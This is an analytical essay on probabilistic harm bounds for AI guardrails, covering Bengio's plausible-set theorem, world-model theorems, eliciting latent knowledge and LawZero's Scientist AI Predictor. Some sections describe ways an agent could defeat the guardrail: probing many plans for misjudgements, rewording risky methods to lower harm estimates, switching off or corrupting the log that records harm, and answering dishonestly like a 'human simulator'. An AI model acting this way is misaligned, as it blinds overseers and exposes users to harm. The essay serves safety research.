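Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, their method can reach a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling, where $n$ is the number of units in each layer. The proof covers only certain kinds of unit. In experiments with ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

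The error in these results is an average over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular network. Training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, and a rare dangerous behaviour may depend on that structure. Wu and colleagues hope developers could use such estimates in training to make catastrophic behaviour much less likely. But training could also favour networks whose probability of catastrophic behaviour the method underestimates.

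*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by splitting a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million, and the model reaches it through six rising levels of a score, with a 10% chance of reaching each level from the one before. In the ideal case, 1,000 independent runs per level, or 6,000 in total, would typically give an estimate within about 25% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy. But if one unusual phrase triggers the output without a gradual rise in the score, the method may miss that phrase and give an estimate that is far too low.

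The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, because underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates can cause false alarms. A sound bound that is 1,000 times the true probability would score poorly on accuracy but might be good enough for a guardrail.

### Searching for the most pessimistic theory

Crude interval propagation gives a bound that is too high, which is safe. But the bound from the plausible set can fall below the true harm probability if the search for the most pessimistic theory stops before finding it.

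Finding that theory can also take far more computation than estimating the posterior average. Suppose a computer can draw theories at random according to their posterior weights. A thousand draws estimate the posterior average to within about 3 percentage points, however many theories there are. But finding a particular theory with a weight of 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of success. A 100-bit theory required an $\alpha$ of $8 \times 10^{-33}$, and finding a theory with a weight near that cutoff would take about $4 \times 10^{32}$ draws.

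A computer can also find an upper bound on the posterior average without examining every theory. In the earlier example with three theories about a backup copy, suppose it has examined only the two most probable ones. Together they have 95% of the weight and contribute 0.57 percentage points to the average. The third theory can add at most 5 percentage points, its whole weight, so the average is at most 5.57%, close to the exact figure of 5.07%. This shortcut doesn't work for the maximum, because any unexamined theory in the plausible set might give a harm probability of 1. The shortcut also requires knowing the remaining weight, which can be hard to compute, and it bounds the posterior average instead of the true harm probability.

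The i.i.d. rule makes the comparison more exact. It picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D) = P(H=1 \mid x,D)\,P(\tau \mid H=1,x,D)$$

The first factor on the right, the posterior average, is the same for every theory, so the rule picks the theory that would be most probable if the action turned out to cause harm. The posterior average is the sum of all the products, and the rule has to find the largest product.

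Finding the most probable explanation of some evidence is known as the MAP (maximum a posteriori) problem. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that it is hard in general. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, show that even approximating it remains NP-hard when all the network's probabilities are bounded away from zero. Dagum and Luby found an efficient way to approximate ordinary probabilities in those same networks, so the average is easier to approximate there than the most probable explanation.

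A theory may also leave some facts open, such as what is in the folder. The computer then has to search over theories and, for each one, average over the open facts. Kwisthout (2007) lists this kind of search as complete for the class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, whereas computing an ordinary probability, posed as a yes-or-no question, is complete for PP. Roughly, the search would probably still be hard for a computer that could compute any average instantly.

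A computer can check every one of 200 hand-written theories. But if each theory combines 40 yes-or-no assumptions, there are about a trillion theories, and each further assumption doubles the number.

Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways to make the search practical. The first is *amortized inference*, training a neural network in advance to approximate the posterior. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network can then generate theories quickly whenever the agent has to choose an action.

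The second is to sample theories at a low *temperature*. At temperature $T$, the computer raises each theory's score to the power $1/T$ and draws theories in proportion to the results, so at a lower temperature it draws the highest-scoring theories more often. In the three-theory example, the theory that no copy exists has a posterior weight of only 5%. If the score is weight times harm probability, the computer draws that theory 89% of the time at temperature 1 and 99% at temperature 1/2. The temperature can also start high and fall gradually, so that the search tries a wide range of theories before concentrating on those with high scores.

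These methods may find alarming theories much faster than drawing from the posterior, but neither is guaranteed to find the worst one. A low-temperature search can get stuck on a moderately pessimistic theory, and an amortized network can miss the worst theory altogether, which is the error Bengio fears most. A guardrail that uses either method therefore relies on an estimate of the bound, which may be too low.

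### An agent that looks for errors

Errors in the estimate become more dangerous when the agent proposing the actions can search for them. Suppose a learned guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful plans. It will almost certainly block a single harmful plan, but with the same average error rate, an agent that can check 100,000 varied harmful plans against it before proposing one will find about ten that pass.

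If training rewards the agent for finishing tasks and the guardrail blocks some of the quickest methods, the agent may learn, without intending any harm, to describe those methods in ways that get a low harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues point out that neural networks are vulnerable to inputs designed to fool them. Verification tools could rule out some loopholes by proving that small changes to an input never change the guardrail's decision, but the guardrail could still misjudge a completely different plan.

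An agent could also corrupt the data that the guardrail learns from, for example by switching off the log that records lost files. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which $H$ means that harm occurred with one in which $H$ means that the log recorded harm. As long as the log works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If the log fails, the second theory will tend to gain weight relative to the first, because the data come from the log.

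With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories will probably stay in the plausible set until the log first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any false records reduce that theory's weight. But this again depends on the search finding the first theory. If it finds only the second, the harm estimate for switching off the log may be close to zero.

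## Whether a bound must model the steps that lead to harm

A guardrail gives the same figure to any two commands that look the same to it, however much data and computation went into building it. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of a case $x$ that the guardrail receives, and let $h(x)$ be the true harm probability of that case. If a bound $b$ is sound for every single case, then for every value $f$ of the features

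$$b(f) \;\ge\; \max_{x:\;\phi(x)=f} h(x)$$

The bound can't be lower than the highest harm probability among all the cases that share those features.

In an invented example, a guardrail checks 1,000 deletion commands. One destroys a vital backup and has a harm probability of 0.5. The other 999 are harmless. If the guardrail has no information about which file each command deletes, a bound that is sound for every command must be at least 0.5 for all of them, so with a 1% threshold the guardrail blocks all 1,000. The average harm probability is 0.0005, so a guardrail that uses the average allows all 1,000, including the dangerous one.

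The average is the right figure if someone picks one of the commands at random. But an agent trying to free up disk space might choose the backup first because it is the largest file, and the harm probability of its first proposal would then be 0.5. Statistical bounds, which only limit an average, have the same weakness.

The plausible-set theorem can give either figure, depending on whether an unknown fact counts as chance within a theory or as a difference between theories. The theorem bounds the harm probability in a given context. If the context leaves out the file, even the true theory may give only 0.0005, and a bound of 0.0005 is then sound. But someone could instead count "this command deletes the backup" as a separate theory with a weight of 0.001. If $\alpha$ is below 0.001, that theory is in the plausible set and the bound is 0.5, which is 1,000 times higher.

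### What a bound can leave out

The argument still holds if the guardrail has only partial information about the file. Suppose it has only the name of the file's folder, and the vital backup is in a folder with 49 harmless files. The bound drops to zero for the 950 commands on files in other folders and stays at 0.5 for the 50 commands on files in this one. The guardrail now allows 95% of the commands and wrongly refuses 49, although it still can't distinguish the backup from the harmless files in its folder.

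In general, to allow a command based on a sound bound, a guardrail needs enough information to rule out every case where the probability of harm exceeds the threshold. It doesn't need to distinguish between acceptable cases, or between harm probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 if both exceed the threshold. It loses nothing by ignoring details that never affect harm, such as the colour of a folder's icon.

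A guardrail can also ignore details that only reduce the risk, but this makes the bound looser. If there is a 5% chance that someone still needs a file, and nine out of ten deleted files can be recovered from the recycle bin, the risk of permanently losing a needed file is 0.5%. A guardrail that doesn't model the recycle bin has to use 5%, so with a 1% threshold it blocks the deletion even though the actual risk is acceptable.

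The largest saving comes from finding one step that harm cannot do without. If harm $H$ can happen only when $B$ happens, then

$$P(H \mid x) \;\le\; P(B \mid x)$$

Suppose a deletion causes permanent loss only if someone still needs the file (20%), no other copy exists (0.5%) and nobody notices before the bin empties (40%). If these conditions are independent, the risk is 0.04%. A guardrail with information only about copies can use 0.5% as an upper bound and allow the command, without modelling the owner's needs or habits.

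However, whoever sets the bound has to know that the step is necessary for harm. Deleting a folder might also crash a program that is using it, and a spare copy wouldn't prevent that. If the crash counts as harm, 0.5% is no longer a sound bound. So a guardrail often doesn't need the probabilities of most steps, but someone still has to know the ways the action could lead to harm.

### Causes that may not be independent

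A bound can also leave out how causes depend on each other. If two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, they can't both fail more often than that, however their failures are related. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together one time in a million, and the bound is a thousand times higher than the true probability.

The gap between the bound and the estimate that assumes independent failures grows with the number of safeguards. A third safeguard with the same failure rate would lower that estimate to one in a billion, but the bound would stay at one in a thousand, because all three might fail for the same reason.

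A little causal knowledge can make the bound much tighter. If the two safeguards are backup disks, and their failures are linked only by a power surge with a probability of one in 100,000, then the probability that both fail is at most the probability of a surge plus roughly one in a million for both failing without a surge. This gives a bound of about one in 90,000 without a model of how either disk works.

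Not knowing how causes depend on one another loosens a bound much less when any one of them is enough for harm. The probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With ten causes at 0.1% each, the bound is 1%, and if the causes are independent, the true probability is 0.996%. In the worst case, where all ten always occur together, the bound is ten times too high.

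*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of sum in a draft safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the draft, a fictional company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The draft allots 1 in 20,000 to harm from human malice, 1 in 40,000 to mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 to scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal the company doesn't share.

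The draft assigns every harm scenario to exactly one branch so that the shares add up, and it assigns scenarios with several causes to the branch of the dominant one. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not tested this rule on such scenarios. The sum would still be an upper bound if the branches overlapped, because counting a scenario twice only makes the total too high. The danger is that a scenario ends up in no branch, for instance because the people responsible for malice and those responsible for scheming each leave it to the other.

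The scheming branch of the argument relies on several layers of protection, including tools that check the agent's code. According to the draft, if the tools miss the same faults, together they catch no more than one tool would. The company therefore needs evidence that its safeguards fail independently before it can multiply their failure rates, although it could add up the probabilities of its routes to harm without knowing how those routes are related.

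### Do good decisions require a causal model?

Some theorems seem to imply that a good guardrail must model the steps that lead to harm in great detail. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, which earns it some utility. The *regret* of the agent's decision rule is how far the rule's expected utility falls short of the best possible. A *causal model* of the environment specifies which variables directly influence which others and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what happens when something forces a variable to change.

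The theorem is about agents that cope with such changes, such as someone unplugging the backup disk. The agent learns what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment, and who has to judge their risks without experimenting on them. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change and every random mixture of changes, then for almost all decision tasks its decisions determine the whole causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model, in which the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret and weak causal links may be missing.

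A guardrail can illustrate how the proof works. Suppose it scores 1 point for allowing a harmless command, −99 for allowing a harmful one, and 0 for refusing. The best rule is to allow a command if its harm probability is below 1%. Suppose also that a deletion is harmless when a copy exists and has harm probability $h_0$ when none does. If someone removes the copy with a known probability $q$, the deletion's harm probability is $q h_0$. If we raise $q$ gradually and the best guardrail starts refusing at $q = 2\%$, we can infer that $h_0$ is 0.5.

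A guardrail that uses only the bound $h_0 \le 1$ would start refusing at $q = 1\%$. It would never allow too much risk, but between 1% and 2% it would refuse commands that are worth allowing, losing up to half a point on each. With an upper bound of 0.6 on $h_0$, it would start refusing at about 1.7% and lose at most a sixth of a point. The loss disappears only when the bound equals the true value. So the theorem requires an accurate model because it requires useful decisions, and a less accurate model is enough if some overcaution is acceptable.

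The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment. If only harm counts and refusing is always safe, refusing is the best decision in every environment, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. This fits the fact that a guardrail that refuses everything needs no model. The assumption can hold once allowed actions bring some reward.

Two other conditions limit how far the result applies to guardrails. First, the agent's decision must not influence the environment. A single check meets this condition if we ask whether the command would cause harm if it ran, because refusing the command doesn't change the answer. Over a long task, a refusal affects what the agent being checked tries next, though the authors expect the result to extend to such cases. Second, the agent making the decision must cope with changes to every variable in the environment. A guardrail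 for an office where backups always work the same way may need to model much less, unless the agent it checks can change how they work.

### Competent agents that don't know about rare disasters

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. Here a *world model* gives the probability of each next state after each action. The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the agent has to run a backup many times and must choose in advance whether to aim for at most $k$ failures or for more than $k$. The value of $k$ at which its choice switches reveals the failure rate. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its success rate is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, its choices determine each probability $P$ to within

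$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

This guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying a file, and a perfect agent handles goals with 1,001 steps, the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.14 percentage points, more than the probability itself. Guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of the true value would take goals with about 200,000 steps. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, or agents that pursue only goals of limited length, may not need to learn about some rare transitions. These could include the transitions that matter most for a guardrail.

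The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails if the agent can permanently destroy the only copy of a thesis, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible harm.

The paper proves that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that cares only about the next step, even if it behaves perfectly. To reach a goal in one step, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, without knowing how likely that is. A guardrail needs slightly more than a ranking, because it compares the harm probability with a threshold. But if it always makes the right decision at a single threshold of 1%, we can infer only whether each action's harm probability is above or below 1%.

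People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby to support the claim that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Both papers on world models point out that the theorem is much weaker than that. It concerns whether the controller's action is a fixed function of the system's state. A controller that does the same thing in every state meets this condition, so a guardrail that refuses everything would meet it too.

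*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the newer results to agents that do well on average rather than on every goal, and to agents that observe only part of their environment. To do well, such an agent must track whichever differences between situations matter for its tasks. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its tasks never test.

A guardrail may also have low average regret while missing the one distinction that matters, between the vital backup and any other file. Under the scoring rule above, a guardrail that allows all 1,000 deletion commands has an expected score of 950, with 999 points gained on the harmless commands and 49 lost on the dangerous one. That is 95% of the maximum, while a guardrail that refuses everything gets zero. A test that requires knowledge of the backup has to give the dangerous command much more weight than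 its frequency suggests.

Richens and colleagues suggest one practical use of the theorems, which is to extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Some of the information a guardrail needs might therefore come from the agent it supervises. But their proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully, and often nobody observes harm directly.

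### Harm that nobody records

A guardrail might learn about harm from a log of lost files. As long as the log is accurate, the theory that harm means losing a file and the theory that harm means the log recording a loss fit the data equally well.

For a predictor, this problem can last forever. If the theory about the log takes 10 fewer bits to write down and each extra bit halves the prior, that theory starts with 1,024 times the weight of the theory about actual losses, and it keeps that advantage while the log works. Suppose the agent then proposes to switch off the log. If the actual-loss theory counts tampering as harm, it gives this action a harm probability of 1, while the log theory gives it 0. If these are the only two theories, the posterior average is about 0.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the tampering.

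The plausible set avoids this problem. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both theories in the set until the record first fails. In the example, an $\alpha$ just under 0.00001 would be small enough for a 1% chance of error. The highest harm probability in the set is then 1, and the guardrail refuses. This is a strong case for a bound over a prediction, because the bound works even though the data can't show which theory is right.

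However, the guarantee ends with the first failure, which an accident can cause as easily as an agent can. Suppose a full disk stops the log from recording a loss, and the actual-loss theory assigned only a 0.1% chance to such a loss going unrecorded. If the log theory predicted the blank entry, the actual-loss theory's weight relative to it falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the actual-loss theory drops out of the plausible set. The guardrail would then allow the agent to switch off the log.

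A more detailed theory that also defined harm as actual loss, but gave the log a 5% chance of missing a loss, would stay in the set, because its weight would fall by a factor of only about 20. Such a theory has to treat the log as a separate mechanism that can fail. A guardrail that learns about harm from an unreliable record therefore needs a theory of how harm gets recorded as well as of how actions cause harm.

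### Eliciting latent knowledge

A similar problem arises when developers train a neural network to answer questions about harm, because the network may have information that they can't check. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train an AI system to report its knowledge honestly, including its knowledge of facts that are hidden from the people asking.

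*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't mention. They can reward correct answers about rainfall, but they can't check answers about sunshine. After training, the system might answer questions about sunshine with its own best guess or with whatever its evaluators would accept as true.

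*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes its names for the two kinds of system from Christiano and colleagues. A *direct translator* reports what the network's internal representations indicate, and a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. If an agent deletes a file and forges the log entry, a direct translator with the relevant knowledge reports harm, while a human simulator reports that everything is fine.

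Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if its feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, even when all the feedback is correct. An honest system and a dishonest one can give the same answers throughout training, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer one over the other. They extend the results to systems that only answer questions, including Bengio's Scientist AI.

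The theorem is less final than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't show that training always fails, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the network's internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites studies in which a network's internal activity helped predict whether a claim was true, even when its output text was misleading.

The people behind the harm bound seem to accept that they need progress here. A co-author of the 2024 paper introduced Bengio's summary of it on the forum LessWrong and expected readers to object that the hard part is getting the Bayesian oracle in the first place, which would involve advances such as eliciting latent knowledge to obtain the harm estimates. The co-author agreed and thought Bengio probably would too.

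A bound might still need less than a full solution. Developers could train 20 systems in different ways and use the highest harm probability that any of them reports. If at least one is a direct translator with accurate knowledge, the bound is sound, even if the developers can't tell which one it is. However, any system that wrongly reports harm can block a useful action, and if all 20 are human simulators, the maximum may be no better than a single answer.

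Sometimes the developers can avoid the problem by making a hidden fact visible. Before the agent deletes a folder, it could restore the backup to another disk, and someone could compare the files. If permanent loss requires that no good copy exists, a match supports a low bound without anyone having to extract that information from a network. Friedl and colleagues make a similar point with Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But they doubt that every fact of interest will become observable, and many harms have no comparable test.

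### Stories about what could go wrong

Bengio hopes that a guardrail will need only partial theories, or short accounts of what could go wrong. In his February 2024 essay, he proposes training a network to generate theories of how an action caused harm, on the assumption that it did. For the deletion command, one theory might be that the backup disk was full, and another that the backup never included this folder.

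He also wants the system to consider every theory that people have written down. A prior that favours short descriptions would help, because the system can refer to a published theory instead of spelling it out. Picking one document out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, far fewer than writing out the theory. If the network covered all of these theories, it would predict harm whenever a plausible human theory did. That would be a substantial achievement, but it would offer little protection against kinds of harm that nobody has written about.

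To allow an action, the guardrail has to account even for stories it hasn't thought of. If it has stories $S_1, \dots, S_k$ about how harm could happen, then

$$P(H \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(S_i \mid x) \;+\; P(\text{harm by some other route} \mid x)$$

The stories can overlap and depend on each other in any way. They don't have to explain the rest of the data, but someone needs an upper bound on the probability of each story and on the last term.

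Past experience could supply the last term, the probability of loss by any other route. Suppose the backup disk is full with probability at most 0.2%, the backup leaves out the folder with probability at most 0.3%, and 3,000 similar deletions caused no loss by any other route. With 95% confidence, the other routes add at most 0.1%, so the bound is 0.6% and a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the command. This calculation requires a description of two ways the loss could happen and a count of past deletions, which is much less than a complete model of the laptop and its owner.

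But the count is an average over past deletions, so it has the same flaw as the average in the example of the 1,000 commands. If the agent proposes an unusual deletion, perhaps because it has found a quicker way to free up space, the risk from other routes could be far above 0.1%. The guardrail then needs a way to detect that this deletion is unlike the earlier ones, which requires information about which differences matter.

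## A later safety argument that rests on an accurate posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to make a guardrail safe by using accurate estimates of harm rather than the pessimistic ones in the 2024 theorems. Their guardrail estimates the posterior average as closely as it can and blocks an output if the estimated harm is too high.

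### Predictor, Explainer and guardrail

The Scientist AI design centres on a neural network called the *Predictor*. It takes a statement in ordinary language, such as "this folder has a current backup", and returns a probability that it is true. Training pushes its answers towards the posterior average over theories, given a fixed set of data. The theories are causal models written as programs, and the prior favours short ones.

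Much of the data is text, and people write many false things. The developers therefore mark each record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a *communication act*, which is someone saying something. If a colleague writes that the backup succeeded, the record shows only that she wrote it. The claim that the backup succeeded is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability.

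A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that may matter for a question, such as "the backup disk was full". The Predictor gives each a probability, and the system can average its answers over several sets of such statements. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare this arrangement to a trustworthy verifier checking the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. A misleading explanation does little damage if the Predictor evaluates it neutrally. But if the Explainer never proposes that the disk was full, the average may leave that risk out.

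The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how releasing an output would change the probability of harm. The output can be an answer to a user or, if the guardrail supervises an agent, a proposed action.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

Let $p_1$ be the estimated probability of harm if the system releases the output, and $p_0$ the probability if it abstains. The guardrail calculates the rise in the logarithm of the odds:

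$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

The guardrail withholds the output if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $g$. Suppose deleting a folder has a 3% risk of losing work, and leaving it alone has a 1% risk because the disk might fail anyway. Deleting the folder roughly triples the odds, so $\Delta$, the natural log of the odds ratio, is about 1.12. If $g$ is 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds, the guardrail blocks the deletion.

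This rule can give very different results from a fixed limit on the harm probability. The guardrail allows an action that raises the risk from 40% to 50%, because its $\Delta$ is only 0.41, but blocks one that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million, because its $\Delta$ is 1.10.

To avoid infinite log-odds, the method raises every probability below a small floor to that floor, and lowers probabilities near 1 to a ceiling in the same way. With a floor of 0.01%, the one-in-a-million action has a $\Delta$ of zero and passes. This prevents refusals over tiny risks, but it also misses any catastrophe whose probability stays below the floor.

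$\Delta$ depends heavily on the baseline, which is the risk of harm without the answer. In a toy example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so it withholds the answer. The example gives no baseline. If the baseline were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7. If it were 29%, $\Delta$ would be about 0.05, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 would release the answer.

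### What replaces the most pessimistic theory

In the earlier example with three theories about a backup copy, the posterior average was about 5%, and the highest harm probability in a large enough plausible set was 90%. The new guardrail uses the 5% plus a margin for the Predictor's error. If the Predictor's answer is always within 1 percentage point of the posterior average, adding 1 point to it gives an upper bound on that average.

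Fornasiere and colleagues state that when two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over them. The resulting estimate, 5% in this example, isn't an upper bound on the true harm probability. If no current copy exists, the true risk is 90%, and adding a margin of 1 point to the estimate makes almost no difference. If a current copy does exist, averaging is an advantage, because 5% is about 50 times too high and 90% is 900 times too high.

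The log-odds rule restores some of the lost caution. In the earlier example, an agent proposes to switch off the log of lost files. The posterior average was about 0.1%, so a guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% allowed the proposal. If the risk with the log left on is 0.01%, switching it off multiplies the odds of harm by almost ten, so $\Delta$ is about 2.3 and the new guardrail blocks the proposal.

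In general, if $g$ allows the odds to double, a theory that predicts harm with certainty can block an action only if its weight is at least about as large as the baseline risk or the floor, whichever is higher. This stops theories with very small weights from blocking everything, which was a serious problem for the plausible set. But it also stops a theory that correctly predicts harm from blocking the action if the theory's weight is too small.

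The rule also requires a very accurate Predictor when harm is rare. Suppose the Predictor estimates a 0.1% risk both with and without an action, so $\Delta$ is zero. If each estimate could be wrong by 0.05 percentage points, the posterior might give 0.15% with the action and 0.05% without it, a threefold difference in risk. The margin of error therefore has to be small compared with the probability of harm, and the paper leaves measuring the Predictor's error to future work.

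The argument still assumes realizability. It also assumes that the data become informative enough to reveal the causal structure, as far as observation allows, and that the mechanisms behind future events have already operated in the past.

### Epistemic caution

The authors don't expect the Predictor to match the posterior on every question. They want it to avoid being nearly certain when the posterior is not, which they call *epistemic caution*. For a chosen level $\rho$, the Predictor $Q$ fails on a question if the posterior average $P$ satisfies either of these conditions:

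$$Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \;\text{ and }\; P > \rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2} \;\text{ and }\; P < 1-\rho$$

With $\rho$ at 2%, an answer of 0.5% is a failure if the posterior gives 3%. An answer of 5% is acceptable even if the posterior gives 40%, because 5% isn't close enough to zero to count as near-certainty. A guardrail with a 10% limit would then allow an action whose risk under the posterior is four times that limit.

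The full definition is stricter because it requires failures to become rare at every level of $\rho$. At a level of 20%, the answer of 5% is a failure. To pass at every level, an answer must be at least half the posterior's figure, and one minus the answer must be at least half of one minus the posterior's figure. So an answer of 20% passes when the posterior gives 40%.

Epistemic caution is much weaker than accuracy. A Predictor that answered 50% to every question would never fail the test of epistemic caution, though it would be useless. Epistemic caution also differs from an upper bound. A guardrail that always gives a harm probability of 1 is sound, but it fails the test on every harmless action. A cautious Predictor, by contrast, may report half the risk that the posterior gives, and the posterior may itself be too low.

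Developers can still use the property to bound the posterior. If the guardrail allows only actions for which the Predictor's answer is below 0.5%, each allowed action has a posterior harm probability of at most 1%, except on questions where the Predictor fails at $\rho = 1\%$. The theorem is that the share of such questions tends to zero as training continues.

Even if the Predictor fails on only 0.01% of a million checks, it still fails 100 times. The 2024 theorem instead limits the chance that the bound fails even once across all the checks.

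The proof of epistemic caution assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions it receives in use. Every failure is an error of more than $\rho/2$, so failures become rare once nearly all errors are smaller than that. Epistemic caution is thus a weaker property than accuracy, but because the proof assumes accuracy, it doesn't show that caution is easier to achieve.

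### Safety in the limit

The simplest safety result is about what happens with unlimited training. Let $a(Q)$ be the rise in the log-odds of harm over a whole deployment guarded by $Q$, compared with withholding every output. Let $A$ be the largest rise that the designers accept, and $Q_t$ the Predictor after $t$ steps of training. If $Q_t$ approaches the posterior $P$, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough, then

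$$\lim_{t\to\infty} a(Q_t) = a(P) \le A$$

The final inequality is an assumption, called guardrail adequacy. Checking each output doesn't guarantee it, because many small risks can add up. Suppose each of 100 outputs raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.7. If the increases add, they total 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%.

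The designers could divide the total among the outputs. But if $A$ is 0.7 and there are 100 outputs, each can raise the odds by only about 0.7%, so the guardrail may block much harmless work. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues mention fixed and adjustable budgets and leave the choice to later work. They also say that anyone deploying the system must first show how these increases combine.

Convergence on nearly all questions may not be enough either. If most of the danger comes from a few unusual questions, the Predictor could be wrong about those and still match the posterior almost everywhere.

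### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a *dangerous* Predictor, meaning one with $a(Q) > A$. It applies at every step of training and doesn't require the Predictor to be accurate.

Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, when the networks have random initial weights. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band. Then

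$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C\,R$$

The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most $C$ times the share for random networks, and so at most $CR$. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is also at most $CR$. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the argument depends on reasons to believe that both are small.

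The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. For this to happen, the chatbot's guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

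But one network makes all 10,000 judgements, so the mistakes can have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors underestimate the harm of gradual flattery in general, and this leads each of them to make all 10,000 mistakes, then about 1% of Predictors are dangerous. The authors call their figure illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They accept that a systematic misunderstanding could make a Predictor dangerous, but they think training would usually penalise the misunderstanding because it would conflict with paraphrases of the same statements and with other evidence.

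An appendix gives an argument based on geometry instead of independence. It treats the errors of Predictors with similar loss as random directions in a high-dimensional space where only a few dimensions matter for the harm. If 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter, they contain 1% of the squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they contain 5% or more is below $10^{-89}$. This assumes that errors spread evenly across the dimensions. If errors about harm barely affect the training loss, a typical Predictor could have 5% of its squared error in the dimensions that matter, and dangerous Predictors would no longer be rare.

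The argument covers only harms that need many wrong judgements or very large errors. But an agent on a laptop could destroy a thesis after one wrong approval. If 1% of the Predictors in some band would give that approval, and this makes them dangerous, then $R$ is at least 1% and the theorem can't give a figure below 1%.

To keep $C$ small, LawZero forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers, a condition it calls *consequence invariance*. Such a signal could reward the Predictor for making its own predictions come true, as in LawZero's example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then loses on purpose. Training on a fixed record of the past never rewards this, but it could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they tend to share some feature that improves the fit to the data.

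The theorem takes randomly initialized networks as its starting point, and under the proposal the Predictor should not start from an existing language model. Developers who adapt such a model into a guardrail would need a new argument for why $R$ is small. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find any would not prove it.

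### Hazards that the posterior misses

In the theorem, the posterior also determines which Predictors count as dangerous. Suppose a backup program silently skips one folder, and no theory with much weight includes this fact. The posterior then gives a low probability of losing work if the agent deletes the folder. A Predictor that reproduces the posterior exactly can count as safe, even though deleting the folder would destroy the only copy.

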